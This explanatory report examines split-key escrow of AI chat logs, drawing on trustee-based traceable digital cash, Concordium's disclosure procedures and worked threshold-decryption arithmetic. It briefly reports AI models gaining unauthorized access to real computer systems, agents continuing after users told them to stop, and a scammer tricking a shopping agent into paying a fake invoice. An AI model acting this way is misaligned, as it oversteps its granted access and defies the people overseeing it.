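# Split-key escrow of AI usage logs, and its model in traceable digital payments

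## What split-key escrow of AI usage logs would mean

Under split-key escrow of AI usage logs, an AI company encrypts its stored records of what people asked a model and what the model answered, and nobody, including the company, can read a record unless several separate key holders cooperate. The arrangement is modeled on digital payment designs that hide who paid whom but let a bank and independent trustees, acting together under a legal order, trace a single transaction. The question is whether it could also let investigators and auditors reconstruct what they need from AI records while keeping everyone else's conversations private.

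When a user asks a chatbot about a diagnosis, the developer (the company that builds and runs the model) processes the text to answer it and then saves a copy, usually in a form that some of its staff can read. Under split-key escrow, the developer would encrypt that copy so that reading it again required the developer plus, say, two out of three outside trustees. A detective with a court order for the conversation would have to present the order to both the developer and the trustees, and each trustee would check it separately before doing its part of the decryption. An employee browsing out of curiosity or a thief who copied the company's disks would find only scrambled data.

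### The working parts

A *usage log* is an AI service's record of who used it, when, and with which model, along with what the user asked and what the model answered. Everything in the log except the text of the conversation is *metadata*: the account, the time, the model, the length of the conversation, and the tools the model called.

Public-key encryption uses a pair of mathematically related keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. This is useful for logs because a server can encrypt each conversation as it ends without being able to decrypt it afterward.

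In a house sale, escrow means that a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it once the agreed conditions are met. In a log escrow, the third parties hold the power to decrypt the logs. Each *trustee* is an independent party that has one share of the private key and acts only on a valid legal demand. A *key share* reveals nothing by itself. In *threshold decryption*, a set number of trustees (*t* out of *n*, such as three out of five) each contribute a partial result, and nobody assembles the whole key. An *opening* is the joint decryption of one record or one identity.

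A designer also has to decide what to lock. *Identity escrow* locks only the link between a record and a person, so a reader might see a conversation without learning whose it was. *Content escrow* locks the text of prompts and answers. Hiding only the account name may conceal little, because people type their names, employers and illnesses into chatbots.

Split-key escrow does not protect a conversation while the model is processing it, because the model needs readable text. Preventing the developer from reading the conversation at that point requires other tools, chiefly confidential computing, which processes data in isolated hardware.

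### Who wants to read the logs

Police want logs as evidence about a suspect, and sometimes to find one. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, of demands to identify whoever typed a particular prompt. Such a demand, a *reverse-prompt search*, starts from the text and works back to a person, so the developer may have to search the conversations of people nobody suspects. Parties to civil lawsuits also want logs, as evidence of what a model produced or what an opponent typed.

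The developers' own safety staff have a different need, which is to see patterns across many exchanges. Anthropic argued in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it misses the pattern. Stolen customer credentials are hard to spot for the same reason. OpenAI made much the same case in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and added that when an AI agent keeps acting after its user has told it to stop, this may become apparent only over the course of a long task.

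Auditors and regulators want to check the developer. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a reviewer needs to know what the model did, in what order, and whether the record is complete, but doesn't need the names of uninvolved users. A detective, by contrast, usually needs one named person's text.

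### Who can read them now

The developer mostly decides who can read user content, under its own rules. OpenAI's account of how it handles consumer data describes letting a limited number of its staff and outside service providers read user content for four purposes: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support and fixing product problems, handling legal matters, and improving its models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI monitors and logs all such access, but it keeps the log itself, so outsiders have to trust that the log is complete.

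How long OpenAI and Anthropic keep the text depends on the product. The terms in the table, current in November 2026, come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its developer documentation on business traffic, and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *API and data retention*. Businesses use an API, or application programming interface, to connect their own software to a model.

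| Service | Normal retention of content | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal obligations, or if OpenAI had already de-identified the chat |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes | A chat that the user saves follows the rule for saved chats |
| Claude, consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if automated systems flag the chat |
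| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days, in abuse-monitoring logs | Approved customers can have their content excluded; longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| Claude API | None by default; 30 days for the most capable models | Up to 2 years for flagged content |

When Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classification score for seven. It can therefore hold a score for five years after deleting the text needed to check it. The two-year rule for flagged text also applies to business customers with a zero-retention contract.

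AI companies have people read users' conversations more routinely than most users suppose. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts, reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, some of them whole, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers can see a summary of the user's stored memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows past uses of the chatbot and roughly where the person may live. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have switched the relevant setting on, and said that it removes account identifiers.

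Users say they care about this. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, Tran, Lu and colleagues found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave email. Nearly half had still discussed health topics with the chatbot. The lawyer Theodore Christakis compared five providers in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) and concluded that users typically cannot assess who may access their conversations.

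Escrow would not automatically stop the contractors from reading conversations, because a split key protects only the copies that the developer locks with it. If the developer sets aside a de-identified copy for model improvement before locking the log, the contractors could still read that copy.

In the second part of the study (June 2026), Christakis describes four routes by which conversations leave the user's control. The provider may refer an alarming conversation to the police, using criteria and with error rates that are almost entirely hidden from the public. The state may compel disclosure by subpoena, court order or warrant, and a preservation request can keep conversations from being erased when the user deletes them. A litigant may obtain conversations in civil discovery, when each side of a lawsuit demands evidence; in one copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty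 million of them, overwhelmingly from people uninvolved in the dispute. A breach may also expose conversations, as open databases and leaky sharing features already have. Christakis's central finding is that the features that make a chatbot useful, including retention, memory and connected tools, also expose its records on all four routes.

Splitting the key would help most against a breach, since a thief would have to break into several organisations instead of one. Its effect on police referral depends on what the developer's systems detect before the text is encrypted. The logs could still be subject to compelled disclosure and legal discovery, but more people would be in a position to object.

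### Does any developer do this already?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's retention terms and their announcements of new privacy systems in 2026 describe no split-key escrow of logs, nor any other arrangement in which an independent trustee holds a share of a key. Both companies have, however, begun to transfer keys to their business customers.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30-day retention for its most capable models from June 9, 2026. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that less than three months later, the company dropped the requirement under pressure from enterprise customers; Microsoft had restricted its internal use of the models over the policy. Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys while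 Anthropic's automated systems scan them for misuse. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use some of the models with no retention. OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. For ordinary business workspaces, OpenAI also lets customers manage the master key that protects OpenAI's data keys, though they must still give OpenAI's systems permission to encrypt and decrypt with it.

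A customer who holds a key is a poor substitute for a trustee. A bank that holds the keys to its employees' AI logs is protected from the developer, but its employees aren't protected from the bank. If the bank is under investigation, the investigator has to ask it for the evidence. People on consumer plans get no key under either company's new system.

OpenAI's Private Retention option comes closer to escrow. OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages, and excludes those logs from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Split-key escrow would also need an outside party, but OpenAI's developer documentation names nobody whose agreement the company would need before the legal exception applied.

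### Four arrangements and a test

The possible arrangements can be compared by asking who can learn what, about how many people, with whose consent, and whether anyone would notice. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, bank security chiefs raised similar questions with Anthropic: who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". The number of people matters because the same legal process can produce an order for one suspect's chats or for twenty million strangers' chats. Detection matters because nobody can challenge unnoticed access.

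The contractor programme does badly on these questions. Hundreds of people could read whole conversations, though not usernames, from a service with more than 900 million users. Users counted as consenting unless they found a setting and switched it off. The public learned of the programme's scale through a leak.

*Readable logs under warrant* is closest to present practice. The developer can read the logs it stores, and the state must persuade a judge before it can read them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in December 2025 that the US Constitution already requires a warrant for chat logs. It also asked AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and publish counts of the demands they receive. These promises affect how many people a search covers and whether anyone notices it, but they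 depend on the company's willingness to keep them and don't limit its own staff's access.

With *no logs*, the provider stores no conversations that could be opened later. Business customers can buy this as zero data retention, though OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic may keep flagged content. Meta went further for consumers in May 2026 by launching a WhatsApp mode in which, according to Christakis, the company cannot read the user's conversation with its AI. But a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm, and an investigator who arrives a month later may find no text to request.

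*Automated checks that disclose only fixed signals* are meant to recover some of that safety without human readers. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, software examines related interactions together, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and may choose to share the content. Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer. Very few people learn anything this way, but a signal that reads "cyber misuse, severe" is not enough to settle a dispute about what happened. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on such designs by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges.

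*Split-key escrow* keeps the text of AI conversations and divides the power to read it among several organisations, which act as trustees. In principle, this limits how many conversations are opened and makes openings easier to detect, because each one requires several trustees to act, and any of them might refuse or keep a record. It does less for consent, because users will seldom have agreed to the particular opening of their conversation. It also preserves an archive that a no-logs service would never have created, and if the trustees approve every request, they do little more than delay access.

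## How a bank and trustees jointly trace a payment

When someone pays by card, the bank records who paid whom, how much and when. In the early 1980s the American cryptographer David Chaum found a way to keep the payer out of that record while letting the bank check that the money was valid. His method uses the *blind signature*, a digital signature on a message that the signer cannot see. Auer, Böhme and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Digital Payments*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compare it to signing a document inside a sealed envelope. Trustees were introduced about a decade later to counter the ways criminals could use untraceable money.

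### A coin the bank cannot recognize

An electronic coin in Chaum's system is a long random serial number with the bank's signature on it. To withdraw ten dollars, Alice has her software pick a serial number, disguise it with a second random number, and send the result to the bank. The bank takes ten dollars from her account and signs the disguised number. Alice's software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original serial number. When she spends the coin at a bookshop, the shop forwards it to the bank, which checks the signature and makes sure nobody has deposited that serial number before. The bank knows Alice withdrew ten dollars and the bookshop deposited ten dollars, but many other customers and shops did the same, and the bank cannot tell which withdrawal matches which deposit.

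With RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the disguise takes one multiplication. The bank publishes a large number N and an exponent e, and keeps secret an exponent d that reverses the effect of e. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by N. Alice's software converts the serial number into a number m, picks a random r, and sends the bank m·rᵉ. The bank raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ·r. Alice's software divides by r to get mᵈ, the bank's signature on m. When a coin later comes back, one value of r would connect it to Alice's withdrawal and another would connect it to Bob's, so the bank could not work out whose coin it was even with unlimited computing power.

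Only the payer gets this protection. The bookshop deposits the coin under its own name, so the bank still sees what the shop earns.

The same property protects an extortionist. Sander and Ta-Shma (1999), in *Auditable, Anonymous Electronic Cash*, credit von Solms and Naccache with describing the "perfect" blackmail. The blackmailer prepares the disguised serial numbers and forces the victim to have the bank sign them. The victim returns the signed results, possibly over a network, and the blackmailer removes the disguise. Neither the victim nor the bank has seen the real serial numbers, so they cannot tell shops which coins to refuse. A ransom in paper money is easier for the police to investigate, because they can note the serial numbers or mark the bills, and someone has to collect the cash in person.

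Markus Jakobsson and Moti Yung described a worse case in 1996. In their "bank robbery", the attacker forces the bank itself to issue disguised coins or give up its signing key. A thief with the key could make any amount of money. Sander and Ta-Shma point out that the bank might notice only when customers had deposited more than it had issued.

### Dividing the power to trace

Cryptographers responded by making anonymity reversible. Ernest Brickell, Peter Gemmell and David Kravitz designed electronic cash in which a trustee could help trace a coin, and other groups soon designed similar systems. The coin still hides the payer from the bank, but it carries information that the trustee can use to remove that anonymity.

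Designs vary greatly in how much the trustee has to do when no one is tracing a payment. In *Revokable and Versatile Electronic Money*, Jakobsson and Yung divide the tracing power between the bank and a consumer-rights organization called the ombudsman. The ombudsman takes part in every withdrawal and keeps information about it, which it releases to the bank if a court orders a trace. Neither can match a coin to an honest payer without the other, and neither can falsely incriminate a user, which matters if the trace is to serve as evidence.

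The ombudsman's constant presence defeats the bank robbery. A coin's validity can be made to depend on both the ombudsman and the bank's signature. After an attack, the bank alerts the shops, which then check coins with the ombudsman before accepting them. In such a robbery, the trace may lead only to the withdrawal session and not to a named person, since robbers seldom identify themselves, but this is enough to blacklist the coins.

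The drawback is that nobody can withdraw money while the ombudsman is offline. To avoid this, *Digital Payment Systems with Passive Anonymity-Revoking Trustees* (Camenisch, Maurer and Stadler, 1996) proposes trustees who take no part in payments or in opening accounts, and act only when there is a justified suspicion. Such a passive trustee is the closer model for AI logs, because an active one would have to be available whenever anybody talked to a chatbot.

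Both designs depend on the parties acting independently. Jakobsson and Yung assume that the bank and the ombudsman do not conspire against users, and that everyone trusts the judge. If the bank and the ombudsman agree to trace a customer without a court order, they can, because the cryptography cannot verify that an order exists.

### From a coin to its owner, and from a suspect to the coins

*Compact E-Cash* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya, 2006) briefly describes a way to trace payments with a trustee, then argues against it. When Alice withdraws a coin, she gives the bank its serial number, encrypted so that only the trustee can read it. When she spends the coin, she gives the shop her public key, which identifies her in the system, also encrypted for the trustee. The shop passes the encrypted public key to the bank along with the coin.

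*Owner tracing* starts with a suspicious coin. Say the police learn that a shop sold stolen goods and want to know who paid with a particular coin:

1. The investigator obtains a court order for that coin and presents it to the bank and the trustee.
2. The bank finds the deposit and sends the trustee the encrypted identity that came with it.
3. The trustee checks the order, decrypts the note, and returns Alice's public key.
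4. The bank looks up the key in its customer register and finds her name.

*Coin tracing* runs the other way. The police already suspect Alice and want to know where her money went:

1. The investigator obtains an order naming Alice.
2. The bank collects the encrypted serial numbers from her withdrawals and sends them to the trustee.
3. The trustee decrypts them.
4. The bank compares the serial numbers with its past deposits and can watch for the rest as shops bring them in.

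A blackmail victim can ask for coin tracing too. The victim knows which withdrawal the blackmailer forced, so the bank and trustee can work out the coins' serial numbers and tell shops to refuse them.

| Party | In ordinary use | After owner tracing | After coin tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Alice's withdrawals and the shops' deposits, with no link between them | That Alice spent this coin at this shop | Where Alice spent each coin the order covers |
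| Shop | A valid coin and an identity it cannot read | Nothing new | Nothing new, unless the bank tells it to refuse a coin |
| Trustee | Nothing | Alice's public key | The serial numbers of Alice's coins |
| Investigator | Whatever raised the suspicion | Alice's name | The shops that deposited her coins |

An order to trace one coin reveals one purchase, whereas an order to trace a person may reveal everything that person bought. A court that does not distinguish between them could easily approve more disclosure than it meant to.

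A criminal could also try to cheat by encrypting nonsense instead of their identity. The payer therefore has to attach a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows the shop that the encrypted note holds the right identity without revealing it. The shop rejects any coin without a valid proof, so the payments it accepts can be traced later.

Some newer work uses "coin tracing" differently, to mean marking a suspicious coin and following it through later payments. *Track me if you can* (2026) takes this approach, with marks that wear off as the coin changes hands.

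### Committees in place of a single trustee

A single trustee is a single target for bribery, hacking and political pressure. Designers of central bank digital currencies (electronic cash issued by a central bank) have therefore divided the trustee's power among the members of a committee.

*PEReDi* (2022) is one such design, described in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (Nardelli, De Sclavis and Iezzi, 2025), a survey by researchers at the Bank of Italy. The payer and the payee each send an encrypted half of the transaction to a group of "maintainers", who jointly run the ledger. No single maintainer can read the transaction. Tracing a payment or a person requires threshold decryption, in which a minimum number of maintainers must cooperate. *PEReDi* is designed to preserve both privacy and tracing even if a limited minority of the participants is corrupted.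 The survey lists no implementation.

*UTT* (Tomescu, Bhat and colleagues, 2022) also uses committees for the bank, the ledger, user registration and the auditor, but it relies mainly on a rule that limits how much money each user can send anonymously each month. Any payment beyond that budget either becomes public or goes through an audit. Nardelli and colleagues explain that the budget is a special token that every anonymous payment must include, and that auditors can top it up after asking for more details. Their survey classifies UTT under anonymity budgets and does not list it among the systems with revocable anonymity.

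A ransom within the victim's monthly budget would pass through UTT anonymously, while in PEReDi the committee could trace it afterward. UTT protects users' privacy more firmly because its auditors have less discretion over small payments. It also has to ensure that each person registers only once, or a money launderer could get a hundred budgets by opening a hundred accounts. According to Tomescu's website, alinush, UTT went through a pilot with Israel's central bank.

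Senn, Judmayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Design Space of Digital Payment Systems with Potential for CBDC*, compared 36 payment designs. They recorded whether each has a *privacy revocation authority*, how widely it spreads trust, and whether anyone can detect that it has revoked a user's privacy. Their privacy ratings assume that an attacker cannot corrupt this authority and that too few members collude to reach the threshold. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing designs, but they mean that users cannot judge from a good privacy rating whether the trustees deserve trust.

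### Concordium's two procedures

Concordium is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and it builds joint tracing into its accounts. Anyone who wants an account must first prove their identity to an outside company, the identity provider, usually by scanning a passport or similar document. Concordium names three providers: Notabene, Digital Trust Solutions and, for businesses, Global Finreg. The provider keeps the person's name and other details but does not know which accounts the person opens. The ledger shows account numbers but no names.

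Concordium links the two with a *public holder identifier*, which it stores on the blockchain in encrypted form. Two out of three "Privacy Guardians", typically law firms, must cooperate to decrypt it. This is identity escrow, and anyone who has the account number can still see the account's activity on the ledger.

Concordium's *Identity disclosure processes* sets out two procedures. Both start with "the Authority", meaning the body that is conducting the investigation.

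In the first case, the Authority has an account number and wants a name. It obtains a court order in the guardians' jurisdiction, copies the encrypted identifier from the blockchain, and sends both to the guardians. Each guardian decrypts its own share of the identifier and returns the result. With two valid results, the Authority can reconstruct the identifier. It then sends the identifier to the identity provider, which returns the matching identity record from its database. If the provider is in another country, the Authority needs a second court order there.

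In the second case, the Authority knows a person's name and wants to find their accounts. It gets an order in the identity providers' jurisdictions and sends the person's details to all the providers. Any provider that finds a match returns the person's record, which contains an encrypted *linking key*. The Authority forwards the linking key to the guardians with an order from their jurisdiction, and again needs answers from two of them. It then uses the reconstructed key to get a list of all the accounts the person opened with that identity.

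Two dishonest guardians could decrypt an identifier from the blockchain without a court order, but they would need the right identity provider's help to link that string of characters to a person. An identity provider that wanted to trace a customer's activity would need two guardians. Linking a name to an account in either direction therefore requires at least three organizations, which is better protection than "two out of three" suggests.

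The Authority has no such limits once the procedure is over. All messages pass through it, and the guardians and identity providers do not communicate with each other. Concordium says that only the Authority has the full power to connect a person with accounts and transfers. This stops the others from building their own files, but it also means that a guardian depends on the Authority for information about the case. Senn and colleagues ask whether anyone can detect a revocation. The published procedure offers the user very little here, since none of the listed steps involves notifying the account holder of the disclosure or recording it on the blockchain.

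It is also somewhat unclear which courts can order disclosure. Concordium's *When the System Is Asked to Open*, a 2026 article on the company's website, says disclosure cannot begin without a Swiss court order and presents Swiss privacy law as a major protection. The technical documentation ties the orders to wherever the guardians and identity providers are based. If Concordium appointed a guardian or provider in another country, that country's courts would also have a role under the documented rule, so the Swiss protection depends on appointments that could change.

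### A payment made by an AI agent

In a scenario from the same article, an AI agent, a program that acts on a person's behalf, makes a payment that triggers an investigation. The court order, the guardians and the identity provider work exactly as before, and the trace ends at the person accountable for the agent.

Concordium also says that its registry of AI agents can show what the agent had permission to do. The registry sets limits on spending, asset types, jurisdiction and risk, which the company says the blockchain enforces. "If it wasn't permitted, it didn't happen," the company writes of the agent's transactions. This is the company's account of its product, and the scenario is hypothetical.

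Even taken at face value, it would answer only part of an investigator's question. If a scammer tricks a shopping agent into paying a fake invoice for forty dollars, the payment may be within the agent's limits. Concordium could identify the agent's owner and show that the payment was permitted. To find out why the agent paid, the investigator would need to see the instructions it received and the web pages it read, which would be in the AI service's usage log if anyone had kept them.

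### How far anyone uses joint tracing

Concordium's accounts carry the encrypted identifier, and Concordium has a procedure for opening it, but neither its documentation nor the 2026 article reports a completed disclosure. The article discusses two real cases to illustrate what investigators face without Concordium's system: the theft of $285 million from Drift Protocol on a different blockchain, and US sanctions over the laundering of $800 million for North Korea. These cases don't show whether two law firms and an identity provider have ever answered an order, how long they took, or whether any of them refused.

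Most lawful access to payment data does not require joint tracing, because the bank can read its own records. An investigator gets the necessary legal authority, and the bank hands over the data. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, does not protect bank records. Banks also report large cash transactions and suspicious activity without being asked. Senn and colleagues note that technical privacy protections are rare in existing payment systems.

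Auer and colleagues distinguish soft from hard privacy in these arrangements. Under *soft privacy*, the data holder can read the records and protects them with access rules. Under *hard privacy*, either the records never exist, or cryptography and secrets held by the user prevent the data holder from reading them. They divide *auditability*, the ability of authorized outsiders to obtain the data, in the same way. With soft auditability, an investigator can get any stored data by making a reasonable case under the law. With hard auditability, a fixed rule that a computer can apply determines what the investigator gets.

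| | Soft privacy | Hard privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft auditability | A bank hands over its records under a court order | The ideal that the BIS paper calls elusive |
| Hard auditability | A bank automatically reports transfers above $10,000 | A system hides every payment below a set limit |

Trustee-based tracing is meant to fall in the top right corner, since the bank cannot read the link between payer and payment, but people can decide to reveal it in a case that no rule foresaw. It falls a little short of the paper's definition of hard privacy because the trustees, rather than the user, hold the secret.

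The paper's table of technologies states that "there do not exist workable technological design proposals" for using secret sharing, a family of methods for dividing data or keys among several holders, in payments. The paper also says that the holders must always be online and must exchange many messages. In one experiment it cites, which simulated trading on real market data, 41% of trades waited more than five seconds and the slowest took 101 seconds.

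Concordium is a partial answer. Its guardians play no role when a customer makes a payment, so they don't need to be online. They act only when an investigator brings an order, and a delay of a few hours would hardly matter then. The BIS paper's complaints about speed apply to systems that process every payment through several key holders. However, Concordium avoids the hardest part by leaving account activity on the ledger and encrypting only the link to a person. It shows that a split key can protect an identity in a working payment network, but not that one could protect the contents of every payment at the scale of a national currency.

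Auer and colleagues lean toward a simpler compromise, "a soft core with a hard shell". The operator encrypts everything by default and deletes the keys after a fixed time, for example six months for individual transactions. Until then, it can give investigators access to selected records if each request is authentic, justified and proportionate, and leaves a trail that auditors can check. An independent body oversees the system. The design limits what a thief can steal and how far back an investigator can look, but the operator can still open records on its own, which trustees are supposed to prevent.

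### The case against a trustee who can trace everyone

Jan Camenisch helped invent passive trustees in 1996. Ten years later, he and his colleagues wrote in *Compact E-Cash* that a trusted third party "contradicts the very definition of electronic cash", because the user is not anonymous to that party. They wanted a system that could trace only users who cheated.

Their solution works for people who spend the same coin twice. In the basic version, the user has a secret key, sk, and each coin contains a random secret number t. At each payment the shop picks a random number R, and the user must reveal

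T = sk + R·t

where the arithmetic again keeps only remainders, this time after division by a fixed prime number. One such equation has two unknowns and gives nothing away. If the user spends the coin again, the second shop will almost certainly pick a different R, and the bank then has two equations, from which it can calculate sk and identify the cheat. An extended version also lets the bank find all the cheat's other coins. No trustee is involved and no honest user can be exposed, but it catches only an offense that shows up in the arithmetic. A coin that pays a ransom looks just like a coin that pays for a book.

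Sander and Ta-Shma had addressed the ransom problem directly. In their design, the bank has no secret signing key for a robber to steal. Instead, it keeps a public list of every coin it issues and publishes a short fingerprint of the list, in a newspaper if necessary. To pay, the user gives a zero-knowledge proof that their coin is on the list, without revealing which one it is. If a kidnapper forces the bank to issue coins, everyone can see which entries it added, and the bank can cancel them once the hostage is safe. Kidnappers know this in advance, so they have less reason to take a hostage. To address money laundering, Sander and Ta-Shma proposed limits on how much anonymous cash a person can hold and on passing it to others. They concluded that the need for escrowed cash "should be reexamined".

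This seriously challenges the case for trustees, since extortion was one of the main reasons for having them. The design's creators said it was not practical in 1999, though later cryptocurrencies such as Zcash have put similar proofs into use. Its weakness is that it cancels money without identifying anyone. A blackmailer who spends the coins before the victim dares to report the crime keeps whatever they bought, and a detective cannot use the design to find out who paid for a murder.

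Coin Center (2025), an American research and advocacy group for cryptocurrency, made the political version of the objection in a comment to the US Treasury. It argued against "universal view keys", which would let the issuer of a digital currency or a government agency decrypt every transaction on a private blockchain, and compared such a key to a microphone in every living room. A split key answers some of the comment's arguments better than others.

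One danger is that whoever steals the master key can read everything. Of the three dangers, splitting the key reduces this one most. Another is that the issuer could expose people who were never its customers and only received its coins from someone else. Concordium avoids this by requiring everyone to identify themselves before opening an account, though Coin Center is unlikely to consider that an improvement. The third is that governments will find new uses for the key once it exists, moving from investigating money laundering to general monitoring and political targeting. A split key slows this down if the trustees are willing to refuse, but it doesn't help if a new law orders all of them to cooperate.

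The critics are right that escrowed cash is not anonymous in the way banknotes are. Having three law firms as trustees does little for someone who fears the courts, or what the courts may become. But the scheme still protects customers from the bank's marketing department, curious employees and most thieves, and for many customers those are the more likely intruders.

Refusing to build a tracing power also may not leave people with more privacy. Auer and colleagues warn that when investigators can't get information from a payment system, regulators demand records from the businesses that exchange its private money for ordinary money. These records can amount to a shadow copy of the system with weaker security and less public scrutiny. Their example is cryptocurrency's "travel rule", which gives some regulators a picture of all the transactions it covers. They suggest that the result may neither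 prevent much crime nor protect honest users.

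## How a decryption key is split and used

Concordium splits each account holder's identifier into shares, and each guardian decrypts one share with its own key. An AI developer could instead encrypt every conversation with one public key and have trustees each hold a share of the matching private key. This requires Shamir secret sharing, which splits the private key among the trustees, and threshold ElGamal decryption, which lets them decrypt with their shares without reassembling the key.

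### Splitting a number

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret into pieces so that any *k* of them recover it and *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. For a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each trustee gets a different point on the line. Any two trustees can draw the line and read off the secret, but one trustee alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A threshold of three needs a parabola, and higher thresholds need more complicated curves.

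Computers do this with remainders. Suppose the secret is 7, any two of three trustees should be able to recover it, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 11. A dealer picks a random slope, such as 3, which gives the line 7 + 3z, where z is the trustee's number. Trustee 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10. Trustee 2 gets 2, the remainder of 7 + 6 = 13, and trustee 3 gets 5, the remainder of 7 + 9 = 16.

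Trustee 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share, 10. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible secrets. Because the dealer picked the slope at random, all eleven secrets are equally likely, and more computing power doesn't help narrow them down.

To recover the secret, two trustees multiply their shares by fixed weights and add the results, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. For trustees 1 and 3, the weights are 3/(3 − 1) and 1/(1 − 3). Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 6, because 2 · 6 = 12, which leaves 1. The weights are therefore 3 · 6 = 18, which leaves 7, and −6, which is the same as 5. Trustee 1's share is 10 and trustee 3's is 5, so the sum is 7 · 10 + 5 · 5 = 95, which leaves 7, the secret.

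Whoever adds the key shares together has the whole key and can read every record it protects. Combining them to carry out a court order for one conversation would therefore let someone read millions of conversations.

### Decrypting without assembling the key

ElGamal encryption lets the trustees apply their shares to one locked record instead. In the example, the modulus 23 and the number 2 are public. Dividing 2¹¹ = 2048 by 23 leaves 1, so the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps and their exponents follow the remainder-of-11 arithmetic above. The public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

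Anyone can recover 7 from 13 here by trying eleven exponents. Real systems have too many exponents for any ordinary computer to try. They use numbers of six hundred digits or more, or points on an elliptic curve, which give the same protection with shorter numbers.

To encrypt the number 9, the developer's server picks a new random number, say 4. It calculates 2⁴ = 16 and a mask of 18, which is the remainder when 13⁴ is divided by 23. It multiplies 9 by the mask to get 162, divides that by 23 to get a remainder of 1, and stores the pair (16, 1). It then deletes the 4 and the 18.

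Opening the pair means working out the mask again from the 16:

1. Trustee 1 raises 16 to the power of its share, 10, and returns 13.
2. Trustee 3 raises 16 to the power of its share, 5, and returns 6.
3. The person opening the record uses the weights 7 and 5 as exponents: 13⁷ leaves 9, 6⁵ leaves 2, and 9 · 2 = 18.
4. Dividing 1 by 18 gives 9, because 18 · 9 = 162 leaves 1.

This works because multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the weighted shares add up to 7 in the exponent. The result is 16⁷, which equals 13⁴ because both are 2²⁸. Nobody calculates the 7 itself. Trustees 1 and 2 would return 13 and 3, with weights 2 and 10, and also get 18.

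The mask opens only this record, provided the server picks a new random number for each record. If faulty software reused 4 for somebody else's record, the same 18 would open both.

### Locking one conversation

The server would generate a fresh random key for each conversation and use it to encrypt the text with a fast symmetric cipher such as AES, which encrypts and decrypts with the same key. It would then use ElGamal to encrypt only that short key, the 9 in the example, for the trustees. They can do their part without receiving the text. Cloud storage already uses this method, called envelope encryption, as *Benchmarking Post-Quantum Key Encapsulation in S3-Compatible Object Storage under Client Concurrency* (2026) explains.

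A second layer of encryption makes the developer's cooperation necessary too. In *SeDe*, a payment design (Chaudhary and Ivey-Law, 2023), the user encrypts transaction data first to a "revoker" and then to a group of guardians. The guardians decide whether to remove the outer layer but never see the data, and even all of them together can't read it without the revoker. In a log escrow, the developer could hold the key to the inner layer and the trustees the key to the outer one, so the developer would be the first to see an opened conversation.

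Plain ElGamal also lets someone disguise a record. Multiplying the 16 in (16, 1) by 2, and the 1 by the public key, 13, gives (9, 13), which looks unrelated but still decrypts to 9. An investigator with an order for Bob's conversation could submit this disguised copy of Alice's locked key under Bob's record number. Bhattacharyya, Bormet and colleagues, in *CCA-Secure Traceable Threshold (ID-based) Encryption and Application*, warn of a similar attack on encrypted blockchain transactions. To prevent such substitutions, the server can attach a proof, tied to the record's identifier, that it knew the random number used to create the ciphertext, and the trustees check this proof before doing anything else.

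### Generating and maintaining the shares

The dealer who chose the line 7 + 3z knows the private key. *Distributed key generation* removes the dealer. Each trustee secretly picks its own line, say 1 + z, 2 + z and 4 + z, and privately sends each of the others a point on it. Trustee 1 ends up with the values 2, 3 and 5, which add up to its share, 10. The other two get their shares, 2 and 5 (modulo 11), in the same way. The three lines add up to 7 + 3z, but no trustee has seen that sum.

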